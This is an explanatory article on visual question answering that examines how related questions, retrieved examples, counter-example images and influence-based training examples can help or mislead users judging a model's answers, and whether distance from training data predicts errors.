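# Related Questions and Answers as Explanations in Visual Question Answering

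## Visual question answering and explanation by related examples

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. The question is in everyday language, and the answer is usually a word or two. For example, a system shown a photograph of a red fire hydrant and asked "What color is the fire hydrant?" should answer "red". *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the task in this open-ended form and named intelligence analysts and people with impaired vision among its likely users.

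If a visual question answering system answers only "red", the user has nothing to judge the answer by. One remedy is to retrieve similar questions, or similar examples from a dataset, and show them with their own answers beside the system's answer. Almost any sensible example will do when the system is right, but choosing one is harder when the system is wrong, because the example has to give the user some reason to doubt the answer.

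### Two datasets

VQA v1, which Agrawal and colleagues released along with their definition, contains 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of pictures that show several objects in context. Crowd workers wrote three questions per image, under instructions to stump a "smart robot" with something any person could easily answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question. A system's answer earns

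accuracy = min(n / 3, 1),

where n is the number of those ten people who gave the same answer, so agreement with three of them counts as fully correct. The human answers are open to dispute too. Under this rule people scored 83.3 percent overall, and 95.8 percent on yes/no questions.

Many questions in VQA v1 have a likely answer whatever the picture shows. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, calculated that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" would score 87 percent, without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image. They built VQA v2 to remove this shortcut. For each question, they showed workers 24 similar COCO images and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*,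 reproduce one of the resulting pairs, in which the answer to "What color is the fire hydrant?" is "red" for one photograph and "black" for the other.

The finished dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs on some 200,000 images, again with ten answers each. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on v1, scored 60.4 percent on v1 and 54.2 percent on v2. A model that read only the question still scored 44 percent on v2, so some of the shortcut remained. Goyal and colleagues call v2 significantly more balanced than v1, while Kabir and colleagues list it as "slightly less biased".

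### From a menu of answers to free text

Early VQA systems were classifiers. The best model of Agrawal and colleagues turned the image and the question into two lists of numbers, multiplied the lists element by element, and passed the product to a network that scored each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset. Those 1,000 covered 82.67 percent of the answers people had given, and the model could not produce any others. Later classifiers chose from 3,000 answers. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) used one of these classifiers in the user experiment with related questions in *Can You Explain That?*.

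The usual system today is a vision-language model, a large generative model that takes images and text as input and writes text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. In *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the model cuts the image into crops, and a vision encoder turns small patches of each crop into lists of numbers. A connector condenses these lists and passes them to the language model with the words of the question. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the image and the text so far.

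Researchers still test vision-language models on VQA v2. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) tested four models on 995 of its questions. Researchers also use newer benchmarks, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) covers "general visual question answering" with four of these, including MMStar and RealWorldQA. The models change faster than the questions used to test them, and *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) already covers GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

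The move to free text affects explanation by examples in two ways. First, it makes answers harder to compare. A classifier picks from a fixed list, so a program can check whether two of its answers match by comparing labels, but two free-text answers may mean the same thing and share no words, so a person or a model has to judge whether they match. Second, it changes how the examples relate to the model's training data. A classifier trained on VQA v2 learned from the same dataset that supplies the recorded examples. Clark and colleagues trained Molmo2 on 2.4 million image questions from 32 datasets, plus captions, video and plain text, so an example from any one dataset is a much smaller part of what the model learned from. For a proprietary model, outsiders may not know whether the example was used in training at all.

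### Embeddings, nearest neighbours and heatmaps

The lists of numbers in these systems are embeddings. An embedding represents an image or a text as a point in a space of many dimensions, so that similar items lie close together. The nearest neighbour of an item is the stored item whose embedding lies closest to its own. Closeness often means straight-line distance,

d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where h(x) is the embedding of x; a common alternative compares the angle between the two lists. Goyal and colleagues found their 24 candidate images with the straight-line measure.

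The choice of embedding determines what "similar" means. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, explain that distances between raw inputs describe the data, while distances between a model's internal representations also reflect the model. Even then, the user may misunderstand why two examples match. If two objects are both red and round, a person may assume that colour made them similar when the model relied on shape. Similarly, the system might select a picture of another red hydrant because of the pavement behind it. Where stored examples are sparse, even the nearest one can be far from the query.

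Agrawal and colleagues answered each new question with the most frequent human answer among its nearest neighbours in the training data. This method scored 42.7 percent, while their best model scored 57.8 percent on the same test. Neighbours therefore carry some information about the right answer, but a user who copied them in 2015 would have done worse than that model.

A heatmap is an overlay that marks the image regions the model weighted most. Ray and colleagues made theirs from attention, the weights by which a network emphasises some parts of its input over others. One version laid a 14-by-14 grid over the picture, and the other weighted up to 100 candidate objects. The user checks whether the bright area falls on the part of the picture that the question is about. However, the bright area can fall on a hydrant while the answer gets the hydrant's colour wrong. Attention also need not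 be a faithful explanation of a model's output, according to earlier work cited by Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*.

### Three kinds of example

Suppose the system has said "red" about the hydrant photograph. The user could see any of three things next to that answer.

A re-answered question is a related question that the system answers about the same image. The user might learn that the system also answers "no" to "Is the hydrant yellow?" and "hydrant" to "What is the red object?". Ray and colleagues discarded candidates that shared too many words with the original, to get related questions rather than paraphrases. The user can then check whether the system's answers about the image are consistent. If the system had answered "yes" to the yellow question, at least one of its answers about the hydrant's colour would be wrong (barring a two-coloured hydrant),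 although the contradiction alone would not show which. Consistency proves less, because a system that mistakes an orange hydrant for a red one may repeat the mistake in every related answer. A user who can see the picture can also compare the related answers with it, and a mistake on an easy related question is a reason to doubt the original answer too.

A recorded example consists of an image, a question and a human-given answer, all taken unchanged from a dataset. For a question about a hydrant's color, the example might show a different hydrant on another street, with the answer "red". The system did not produce that answer. The user has to decide whether it applies to their own image by comparing the feature the question asks about in both images, which is impossible for someone who cannot see their own image.

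Related examples can also mislead. Agrawal and colleagues note that people can sometimes answer a question about the colour of a fire hydrant from common sense, without seeing the image. A row of red hydrants would support the answer "red" even if the system had ignored the user's photograph, and even if the hydrant in it were black. Poché and colleagues add that the model's prediction for the retrieved example may differ from its prediction for the user's item, in which case the example confuses the user instead of reassuring them.

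A counter-example image is an image similar to the user's for which the same question has a different answer. Goyal and colleagues proposed using such images as explanations. Asked the colour of a hydrant, the system answers "red", adds "unlike this", and shows a hydrant of another colour. The user can then look for the difference that changes the answer and check their own picture for it. The question has to make sense for both images, so a picture without a woman can't be a counter-example for "What is the woman doing?" For 22 percent of the v1 questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24 candidates. They tended to give up when asked, for instance, for a banana that was not yellow.

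A good pair also does not show whether the system can tell its two images apart. Goyal and colleagues found that one classifier trained on v1 gave the same answer to both images in 59.9 percent of pairs. Training on the balanced data reduced this to 49.4 percent. Unless the user also sees the system's answer for the black hydrant, the counter-example shows only a distinction that people made. Goyal and colleagues left showing that second answer to future work.

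### What the examples are for

People who propose explanations tend to conflate three aims: showing what caused the answer, helping the user predict what the system will do, and helping the user accept right answers and reject wrong ones. An example can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others.

Revealing causes is the most demanding technically. Yao and colleagues estimate how a vision-language model's error on a given answer would change if one training example had counted for more. Their influence score is

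I = −g*ᵀ C⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient for the training example (the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters), g* is the gradient for the answer under study, and C describes how sharply the error curves as the parameters change. They then divide the score among internal features that correspond to phrases and image regions. To test whether those features matter, they removed them. On GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, removing the 256 features with the highest influence changed 38.3 percent of the answers of a Gemma model, while removing 256 chosen by strength of activation changed 8.3 percent.

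Nearest-neighbour retrieval involves no such intervention. A stored image can closely resemble the user's but have had little effect on the model, and a re-answered question is not training data. The method therefore cannot show that either one is the reason for the answer.

Goyal and colleagues hoped that counter-examples would help users build a better mental model of what the system's responses mean. But an accurate mental model can let users predict the system's answers without helping them judge whether those answers are correct. For example, a user who learns that a system answers "red" for every hydrant can predict its answers perfectly but still not know whether a particular hydrant is red.

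The main test of related examples is whether they help users accept right answers and reject wrong ones, since that is the decision users face. The risk is overreliance, which means accepting the system's answer when it is wrong. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan et al., 2025) describes a vision-language model that is asked what period of the day a photograph reflects. It wrongly answers "noon" and cites a clock on a building and the fall of the shadows, which sounds convincing to a reader who cannot see the picture. In the paper's experiment, participants judged such answers without seeing the images. Adding scores for the quality of each explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The explanations were written justifications, so the result is not direct evidence about related examples, but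 it shows that overreliance can be measured and that what appears next to an answer can reduce it.

By this standard, some common praise for examples looks doubtful. Poché and colleagues report that users generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations, but being convincing is a drawback when the answer is wrong. Goyal and colleagues wanted counter-examples to build trust and help users spot failures, but they measured how often their model recovered the image a worker had picked and did not test users' decisions.

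Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a user who accepts every answer makes 80 correct decisions and catches none of the 20 errors. An explanation that led her to reject 15 wrong answers and 15 right ones would leave her total at 80, even though it changed 30 of her decisions. The study in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) gave participants heatmaps over scanned pages and asked each of them to judge four correct predictions and two incorrect ones. Accepting all six would score two thirds, so only the separate rates for right and wrong answers can show whether an explanation helped.

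## How related questions and answers are retrieved

How a program picks its examples partly determines whether they can expose a wrong answer. A search for examples that best fit the system's answer will tend to find support for it, even when the answer is wrong. Ray and colleagues search for questions close in meaning to the user's, while Goyal and colleagues search for images that resemble the user's but have a different answer. Neither method looks for the training examples that led the model to its answer, which takes a different and much more computationally demanding calculation.

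### Related questions about the same image

Ray and colleagues produce re-answered questions in four steps:

1. The program feeds the user's question, together with an answer to it, into the VQA model's own question encoder, the component that turns the words of a question into an embedding.
2. It finds five questions in the VQA v2 validation set whose embeddings lie close to this one.
3. It rejects those that share a lot of words with the user's question.
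4. The VQA model answers the remaining questions about the user's image, and the user sees them with the model's answers.

The paper's example is the question "What is in the image?" with the answer "skateboarder". The question could be asked about any photograph, so the questions most similar to it are likely to be just as vague ("What is in this picture?"), and the user would learn little from the model's answers to them. Adding "skateboarder" makes the query more similar to questions that people asked about pictures of skateboarding, perhaps "Is the man doing a trick?" or "What is he wearing on his head?". If the model answers "yes" and "helmet", the user has two specific claims to check against the picture.

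However, the query contains no image. Crowd workers wrote the candidate questions about other photographs, and none of the four steps checks whether they suit the user's image. A classifier that picks from a fixed list always returns an answer, so it may answer "hat" about a bareheaded skateboarder. The user might then doubt the correct answer "skateboarder" because of a question that doesn't apply to the image.

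The filter on shared words is also crude. "What does the photo show?" shares few words with "What is in the image?", so it could pass as a related question although it is a paraphrase. "Is the hydrant yellow?" differs by one word from "Is the hydrant red?", so a strict filter would reject it, even though answering "yes" to both would reveal a mistake. Because the filter runs after the search, the user may see fewer than five questions.

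The validation set holds about 214,000 image-question pairs, which developers keep out of training so that they can test a model on new questions. A related question from this set therefore cannot show what the model learned from. The procedure keeps only the question's wording and drops its original photograph and ten human answers. The user sees how the model behaves on their own image, so an interface would be wrong to present the related questions as past cases on which the model based its answer.

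### The predicted answer in the query

Ray and colleagues do not specify whether the answer in the query is the model's prediction or a correct answer from the dataset. In everyday use, only the prediction is available. *How to Configure Good In-Context Sequence for Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes the same difficulty in a related task, choosing worked examples for a model's prompt. One of its methods matches question and answer together. This is impossible for a new question whose answer is unknown, so the substitute is to generate a "pseudo answer" and search with that.

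If the query includes the model's prediction, a wrong prediction will steer the search towards questions that fit it, though this is an inference from the procedure, not a measured result. For example, if the photograph shows a skateboarder and the model predicts "surfer", the search will favour questions about surfing. It might retrieve "What color is the surfboard?", which assumes there is a surfboard, and any colour the model gives in reply will seem to confirm the wrong prediction.

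The steering could also help users notice a wrong answer. The model might answer "no" to "Is there a wave?", which would conflict with "surfer". A user who can see the picture may not even need the answers, because questions about surfing would look odd beside a photograph of a car park. Someone who cannot see the picture doesn't have that clue, and if the model's answers happen to agree, they form a believable description of the wrong scene. The steering is probably strongest for vague questions. "What color is the fire hydrant?" already contains most of the detail the search needs, so adding "red" or "yellow" should change the results less.

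### Choosing an image with a different answer

Goyal and colleagues trained a single model to answer a question about an image and then pick a counter-example from the image's 24 nearest neighbours. For training, they used the images that crowd workers had picked by hand while building VQA v2. They did not use the simpler method of taking the neighbour for which the model gives its own answer the lowest probability, because that probability can also be low when the question makes no sense for the neighbour.

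The model has a shared base and two "heads", small networks that each use the base's output for one task. For each of 25 images, the original and its 24 neighbours, the base combines the image and the question into a joint embedding, using the same multiplication as the classifier of Agrawal and colleagues. The answering head takes the original image's joint embedding and gives each possible answer a probability. The explaining head takes the neighbours' joint embeddings and the answer it has to explain, maps them into a common space, and computes an inner product for each neighbour. A last layer turns the 24 products into 24 scores, and the highest-scoring neighbour is the model's top-ranked counter-example.

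Both heads learn from one loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L = −log P(A | I, Q) + λ Σᵢ max(0, M − (S(I′) − S(Iᵢ))).

In the first term, I is the original image, Q is the question, A is the human answer, and P(A | I, Q) is the probability that the answering head gives to A. In the second, I′ is the image the worker picked, Iᵢ is each of the other 23 neighbours, and S is the score from the explaining head. M is the margin by which the score of I′ should exceed each of the others, and λ sets how much explaining counts relative to answering. For example, if M is 1, I′ scores 2.0 and another neighbour scores 1.4, the gap is 0.6 and that neighbour adds 0.4 to the sum. A neighbour that scored 0.5 would add nothing, because the gap of 1.5 is larger than M.

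Goyal and colleagues measured the result with Recall@5, the percentage of cases in which the worker's image ranks in the top five of the 24.

| Ranking of the 24 neighbours | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20.79 |
| Lowest probability of the answer, from a VQA model | 21.65 |
| Most similar image first | 42.84 |
| Trained explaining head | 43.39 |

The trained head beat image distance by 0.55 points. Ranking by image distance, which ignores both the question and the answer, therefore achieved nearly all of the trained head's advantage over random order. Ranking by the VQA model's own probabilities was hardly better than chance.

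Recall@5 is a rough measure here. Workers only had to find one image that fitted, so a neighbour they passed over may be just as good but still count as a miss. Some bad examples also count as hits, because when ten other workers answered the question for the chosen image, their most common answer was the same as the original one for about 9 percent of questions.

A bigger gap for users who want to catch errors is that the explaining head learned to explain the human answer, not the model's. Goyal and colleagues gave it the human answer in both training and evaluation because workers had picked the images to contrast with that answer. Suppose the hydrant is red and the model answers "yellow". The worker looked for a hydrant that was not red and may well have picked a yellow one, so the explanation could read "yellow, unlike this" beside a yellow hydrant. The head might avoid this mistake,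 since it receives the answer as an input and could have learned to find images that conflict with any answer. But the recall figures cover only correct answers, and there was no user test.

Grand and Kim (2018), in *On the Flip Side*, improved on the earlier scores for the same task. They also found that the joint representations inside a leading VQA model of the time did not meaningfully help. Apparently, a model can learn to answer questions well without learning much that helps identify a good counter-example.

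A more recent alternative is to edit the picture instead of searching for another. *VisualFLIP* (2026) is a benchmark of image pairs with the same question and different answers. For its real photographs, a multimodal model lists the objects and attributes that the question depends on, *VisualFLIP* changes exactly one of them, and people check the finished pair. An edited photograph of a hydrant would differ from the user's only in colour, whereas a retrieved one may also differ in street, lighting and angle, leaving the user to work out which difference matters. But the benchmark tests models rather than explaining answers to users, and its pairs start from a known correct answer, which a user with a new photograph does not have.

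### Similar question, similar image or both

A recorded example has a question and a picture, and a program can match it to the user's case on either. Matching on the question "What color is the fire hydrant?" brings up other questions about the colour of hydrants, with pictures that may look nothing like the user's. Matching on the image brings up similar streets, but the questions may be about parked cars. *How to Configure Good In-Context Sequence for Visual Question Answering* includes both methods. It takes its embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space, and ranks candidates by cosine similarity,

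cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

The third option is to match on the VQA model's joint embedding of image and question. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes this kind of search for a network that classifies heartbeats. The program uses the activations of one hidden layer as the embedding, computes them for the new heartbeat and all 81,123 training heartbeats, and returns the closest from the training set. In a VQA model, the layer would have to come after the image and question are combined. A neighbour found this way is a case that the model represents similarly to the user's.

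That closeness to the model is also a weakness when the model is wrong. If the model represents orange hydrants much like red ones and answers "red" for an orange hydrant, the retrieved neighbours will include red hydrants with the human answer "red", which will support the model's wrong answer. An image search with a separate model might have found orange hydrants instead.

Poché and colleagues describe one more variant, COLE, which computes a heatmap or similar map for every stored item and compares the maps:

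d(z, z′) = ‖c(z) − c(z′)‖,

where c(z) lists how much each part of the input z contributed to the model's output. Two items are close if the model relied on similar parts of them. It inherits any fault in the maps.

### Estimating what a training example did

All of these searches measure similarity, which doesn't show whether a training example affected an answer. Deleting the example and retraining the model would show its effect, but doing this for every example in a large dataset would take too much computation. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a technique from statistics to estimate the effect without retraining.

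Let z be a training example, θ̂ the trained model's parameters, and L(z, θ̂) the loss on z. Suppose that training had given z a slightly larger weight, by an amount ε. The parameters would then have shifted at the rate

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole training set. It measures curvature, like C in the score that Yao and colleagues later used for vision-language models. Multiplying this shift by the gradient for the case under study, z*, gives the influence of z on it:

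I(z, z*) = −∇L(z*, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

z was harmful if its influence is positive, because more weight on z would have raised the loss on z*, and helpful if its influence is negative (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). Deleting z from a set of n examples is equivalent to setting ε = −1/n, so the loss on z* should change by about −I/n.

Whether a training example counts as helpful depends on which answer is used in the loss for z*. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the predicted answer and reverses the sign, so that a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in that prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the top-scoring examples are those that pushed the model towards the error. They could be very informative to a developer, but they will mislead a user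 who takes them for supporting evidence.

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), as *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) states. Deep networks do not satisfy this condition. Koh and Liang checked their estimates against actual retraining. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network whose training had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples, after they added a correction term to the Hessian. That network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is limited evidence for accuracy on models of today's size, which need further approximations.

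### Why a similar example need not be a cause

A close neighbour may have had almost no effect on the model. One reason is that, in the formula, an example acts on the model through its gradient, which is close to zero if the model already fits the example almost perfectly. Koh and Liang note that examples with high loss have more influence, so an odd or mislabelled picture can matter more than a typical one.

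The other reason is H⁻¹, which accounts for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. If a thousand photographs of red hydrants all push the model in the same direction, deleting any one of them changes very little, so even the photograph most similar to the user's may have little influence.

Training images can also influence a prediction without resembling the test image. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. The first worked much like a soft nearest-neighbour rule. Its training images had less influence the further they were from the test image in pixel space, and fish close to the test fish mostly helped. The second was based on a deep network, and some of the most helpful training images for recognising a fish were dogs that were very different from it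 in the model's representation. On the digits, they also found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7. A nearest-neighbour display would leave out the helpful dogs and could not show that the 7 was harmful.

Influence can be useful when a model is wrong. In a hospital example from the same work, Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They first removed 20 children who had not returned, which left four children in the training data, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children were the most influential training examples, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Someone debugging the model could act on that, but a person using the prediction would find it harder to draw the right conclusion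 from four patient records.

### Gradient similarity and the tests of Hanawa and colleagues

An approach that needs less computation omits the Hessian and compares gradients directly. If g is the loss gradient for the case under study and g′ is the loss gradient for a training example, their dot product, gᵀg′, estimates how much one small training step on the example would reduce the loss on the case. The cosine, cos(g, g′), measures only how closely the directions of the two gradients match.

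Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared measures of both kinds on six datasets of images, text and tables. They set three minimum requirements:

- **Model randomisation.** They ranked the training examples by relevance using a trained model, and again using an untrained one with random parameters. If the two rankings agree, the measure ignores the model and fails.
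- **Identical class.** The top-ranked example should belong to the class that the model predicted. Otherwise the explanation amounts to "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog".
- **Identical subclass.** They merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained on those. The top-ranked example should still come from the same original class, so that a frog does not explain why a cat is an animal.

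The last two columns give the average share of test cases that passed. H^(−1/2) is the inverse square root of the Hessian, and the influence function appears without its minus sign, so that higher means more helpful.

| Measure | Formula | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | cos(x, x′) | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | cos(h, h′) | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
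| Influence function | gᵀH⁻¹g′ | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | cos(H^(−1/2)g, H^(−1/2)g′) | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | gᵀg′ | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | cos(g, g′) | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last hidden layer was much better than raw inputs at finding an example of the predicted class, but hardly better at finding one of the same original kind. This is expected, because the layer is trained to separate the classes. In a VQA model, a neighbour retrieved from that layer may well share the answer "red" but involve a different object, such as a bus.

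On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the influence function passed the identical class test in only 10 percent of cases with a small convolutional network. This is no better than random choice, which *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes has an expected score of one divided by the number of classes. Hanawa and colleagues traced the failure to a few training images with very large gradients. A dot product grows with the length of the vectors, so these images ranked highest for test images of every class.

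Taking a cosine removes the effect of vector length. Relative influence, from *RelatIF* (2020), applies this to the influence function. It did far better on average, but reached only 12 percent on the same CIFAR-10 network.

These low scores do not prove that the influence estimates were wrong. The dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish would also fail the identical class test, and a few unusual images may have had an outsized effect on the model. Hanawa and colleagues designed the two class tests to check whether an example would seem plausible to a user, not whether it caused the answer. Still, a method that shows every user the same few odd pictures explains little. Hanawa and colleagues also left the influence function out for a network of 2.2 million parameters because even an approximate matrix calculation took too long.

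They recommend the gradient cosine. For a user trying to catch errors, though, its near-perfect score on the identical class test is a warning. The test compares the example with the class the model predicted, whether or not the prediction is right, so a measure that passes 99.6 percent of the time will almost always supply support for a wrong answer too. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show how this comes about:

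cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) cos(x, x′),

where r is the list of predicted probabilities minus the list that has a 1 for the case's label and 0 elsewhere. The factor cos(r, r′) is never negative when the two labels match, and it can be negative when they differ. Since the label of the case under study is the model's own prediction, the measure favours examples that agree with the prediction, much as a query that contains the predicted answer would.

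Hanawa and colleagues defend the identical class test by arguing that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A user who reads "cat, because of this dog" may dismiss a model that was right. That concern is fair, but when the model is wrong, the mismatched dog is the only hint the user gets. Their results do not show how often a mismatch accompanies a wrong prediction, because the identical subclass test used only correct predictions and the identical class scores combine correct and wrong ones. The small CIFAR-10 network was right 72 percent of the time, and its top-ranked neighbour by last-layer cosine had a different label from the prediction in 22 percent of cases. If most of those mismatches occurred among the 28 percent of predictions that were wrong, they would be a useful warning, but if they were spread evenly, most would cast doubt on correct answers.

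## Does distance from the nearest training examples predict errors?

Even when a retrieved example's answer agrees with the system's, a large distance between the example and the new question and photograph might be a reason for doubt, because a model is presumably more likely to fail on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Researchers testing early VQA models found a moderate link between distance and errors in two models and a very weak one in the most accurate model. Distance also doesn't help predict errors on familiar questions with unusual answers, which much more recent models still make.

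### Copying a neighbour's answer

The nearest-neighbour baseline that Agrawal and colleagues built in 2015 shows how well a program can answer questions using only similar training examples. For each new question, the program finds the four training questions closest in meaning, measured by the cosine between sentence embeddings. It then picks the one whose photograph is most similar to the new photograph and gives the answer that people most often gave to that question.

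| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most popular answer for the question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 42.70 | 71.89 | 24.36 | 21.94 |
| Best model without the image | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Best model | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |

On yes/no questions, copying a neighbour's answer scored one point more than answering "yes" every time. On counting questions, it did worse than always giving the most common number, which makes sense because similar photographs of zebras can contain different numbers of zebras. Copying helped most on the remaining questions, but still scored about half as much as the best model. The program had only four photographs to choose from, so the "most similar" one may not have been similar.

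### Distance and accuracy in three models

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested whether models fail on cases far from their training data. They used three classifiers: the best model from 2015, a later one with attention, and the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge. All three were trained on the VQA v1 training set and tested on questions from its validation set.

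For each validation question, they took the model's joint embedding of image and question, just before the layer that picks the answer. They then found the k nearest training cases and averaged the distances:

D(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ d(x, xᵢ),

where x is the new case and xᵢ is its i-th neighbour. The distance d was the straight-line distance for the first model and a cosine distance for the other two. A negative correlation between D and accuracy means that the model does worse on cases further from its training data.

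| Model | Accuracy (%) | k | Correlation with accuracy | Mistakes predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2015, no attention | 54.13 | 50 | −0.41 | 67.5 |
| With attention | 57.02 | 15 | −0.42 | 66.7 |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60.36 | 1 | −0.14 (not significant) | 55.08 |

Going by the squared correlations, distance accounts for about 17 percent of the variation for the first two models and 2 percent for the winner. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh take the winner's weak correlation as a sign that it handles unfamiliar cases better. That may be right, but distance in the winner's embedding may also be a poorer measure of unfamiliarity, and three models are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

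The figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the k that gave the strongest correlation for each model. Their use of "significant" is puzzling too. The validation set has more than 100,000 questions, and a correlation of −0.14 would fail the usual 5 percent test only with fewer than about 200 data points. Either they tested far fewer points or they used the word loosely to mean "strong".

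### The missing false-alarm rate

The last column of the table gives the share of mistakes that checking the distance predicted, which was 67.5 percent for the first model. This looks more useful to a user than the correlations, but Agrawal, Batra and Parikh give neither the threshold they used nor the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that the same check would flag. Without that rate, the 67.5 percent means little, because a check that flagged 67.5 percent of answers at random would catch about the same share of mistakes.

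The correlations allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes and right answers a distance threshold would flag, if the distances for the two groups follow bell curves that differ only in their averages. With a correlation of −0.41, a threshold that is equally accurate on both groups would flag 67 percent of the mistakes and 33 percent of the right answers. With −0.14, it would flag 56 and 44 percent. The estimates for mistakes are close to the published shares, so the actual shares of right answers flagged were probably close to the estimates too, but this is a guess.

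On this guess, the first model would make about 459 mistakes in 1,000 answers, if we read its accuracy score as the share of right answers. The check would flag 310 of those mistakes, along with roughly 180 right answers, so 63 percent of its warnings would be correct. For the challenge winner, about 45 percent of the warnings would be correct, but 40 percent of all that model's answers are wrong, so a user would learn almost nothing from a warning.

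### The wedding reception and the green cones

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh illustrate two ways in which the first model fails. One test question was "What type of reception is being attended?", and the right answer was "wedding". The training data contained nothing similar, and the nearest cases were about exercise equipment and desserts. The three nearest were at distances of 15.05, 15.13 and 15.17, compared with averages of 8.74, 9.23 and 9.50 for correct answers. A user who saw an exercise bike next to a photograph of a wedding would hardly need the distances to notice the mismatch.

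The other question was "What color are the safety cones?", and the cones were green. The training data contained almost the same question, but about orange cones. The model answered incorrectly, presumably with "orange". Because the neighbours are close, a distance check would not flag the error, and a user who looked at them would see orange cones that seem to support the wrong answer. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh conclude that the model could not combine "green" and "cone", although it had seen both in training.

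Other failures are harder for users to tell apart from correct answers. The model answered "dessert" to "What kind of food is this?" when the food was cereal with fruit. The neighbours had the same question, with answers such as "dessert", "pizza" and "salad". Such disagreement might make a user suspicious, but it also occurs when the model is right. For example, the model correctly answered "playing wii" to "What is the woman doing?", and the neighbours' answers included "talking on phone" and "waiting".

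In another case, the model answered "black and white" when asked for the breed of a Clydesdale horse. The neighbours were close and their answer was "brown", which is not a breed either. A careful user could infer that the model had probably learned to answer breed questions with a colour. Close neighbours can therefore sometimes help users notice a mistake, if the neighbours' own answers are odd enough.

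Agrawal, Batra and Parikh measured failures like the green-cone example by comparing answers instead of questions. They represented each answer with word embeddings and averaged the distances from the correct answer to the answers of the nearest training cases. This average correlated with accuracy at −0.62 for the first two models and −0.47 for the challenge winner. It also identified 74.19, 75.41 and 70.17 percent of the three models' mistakes, but they again reported no false-alarm rate.

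These are the strongest correlations in the study, but the researchers point out that they cannot be used to warn of errors. Calculating the distance requires the correct answer, and anyone who already knew that the cones were green would have no reason to ask. Using the model's answer instead would make things worse. If the model wrongly answered "orange", the distance from the neighbours' "orange" would be zero, so the mistake would look as safe as possible.

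For the challenge winner, the distance between cases was almost unrelated to accuracy, but the distance between answers was still clearly related to it. If this holds for other models, then as models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will be hard to detect because the nearest training examples are close.

One likely cause is that these models relied heavily on the question. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh looked at 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 images. The first model gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56 percent of those questions, and the winner did so on 40 percent. If the image often doesn't change the answer, it probably has little effect on the joint embedding either, so green cones would end up close to orange ones.

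### Unusual answers in recent models

Vision-language models are far more accurate than these classifiers, but they make a similar mistake. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested 25 of these models on 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Each rare image had a typical counterpart for which the same question had a different answer. The models' average accuracy fell from 71 percent on typical anatomy to 28 percent on the rare variants. Three medical students scored 91.2 percent on typical anatomy and 83.0 percent on the rare variants.

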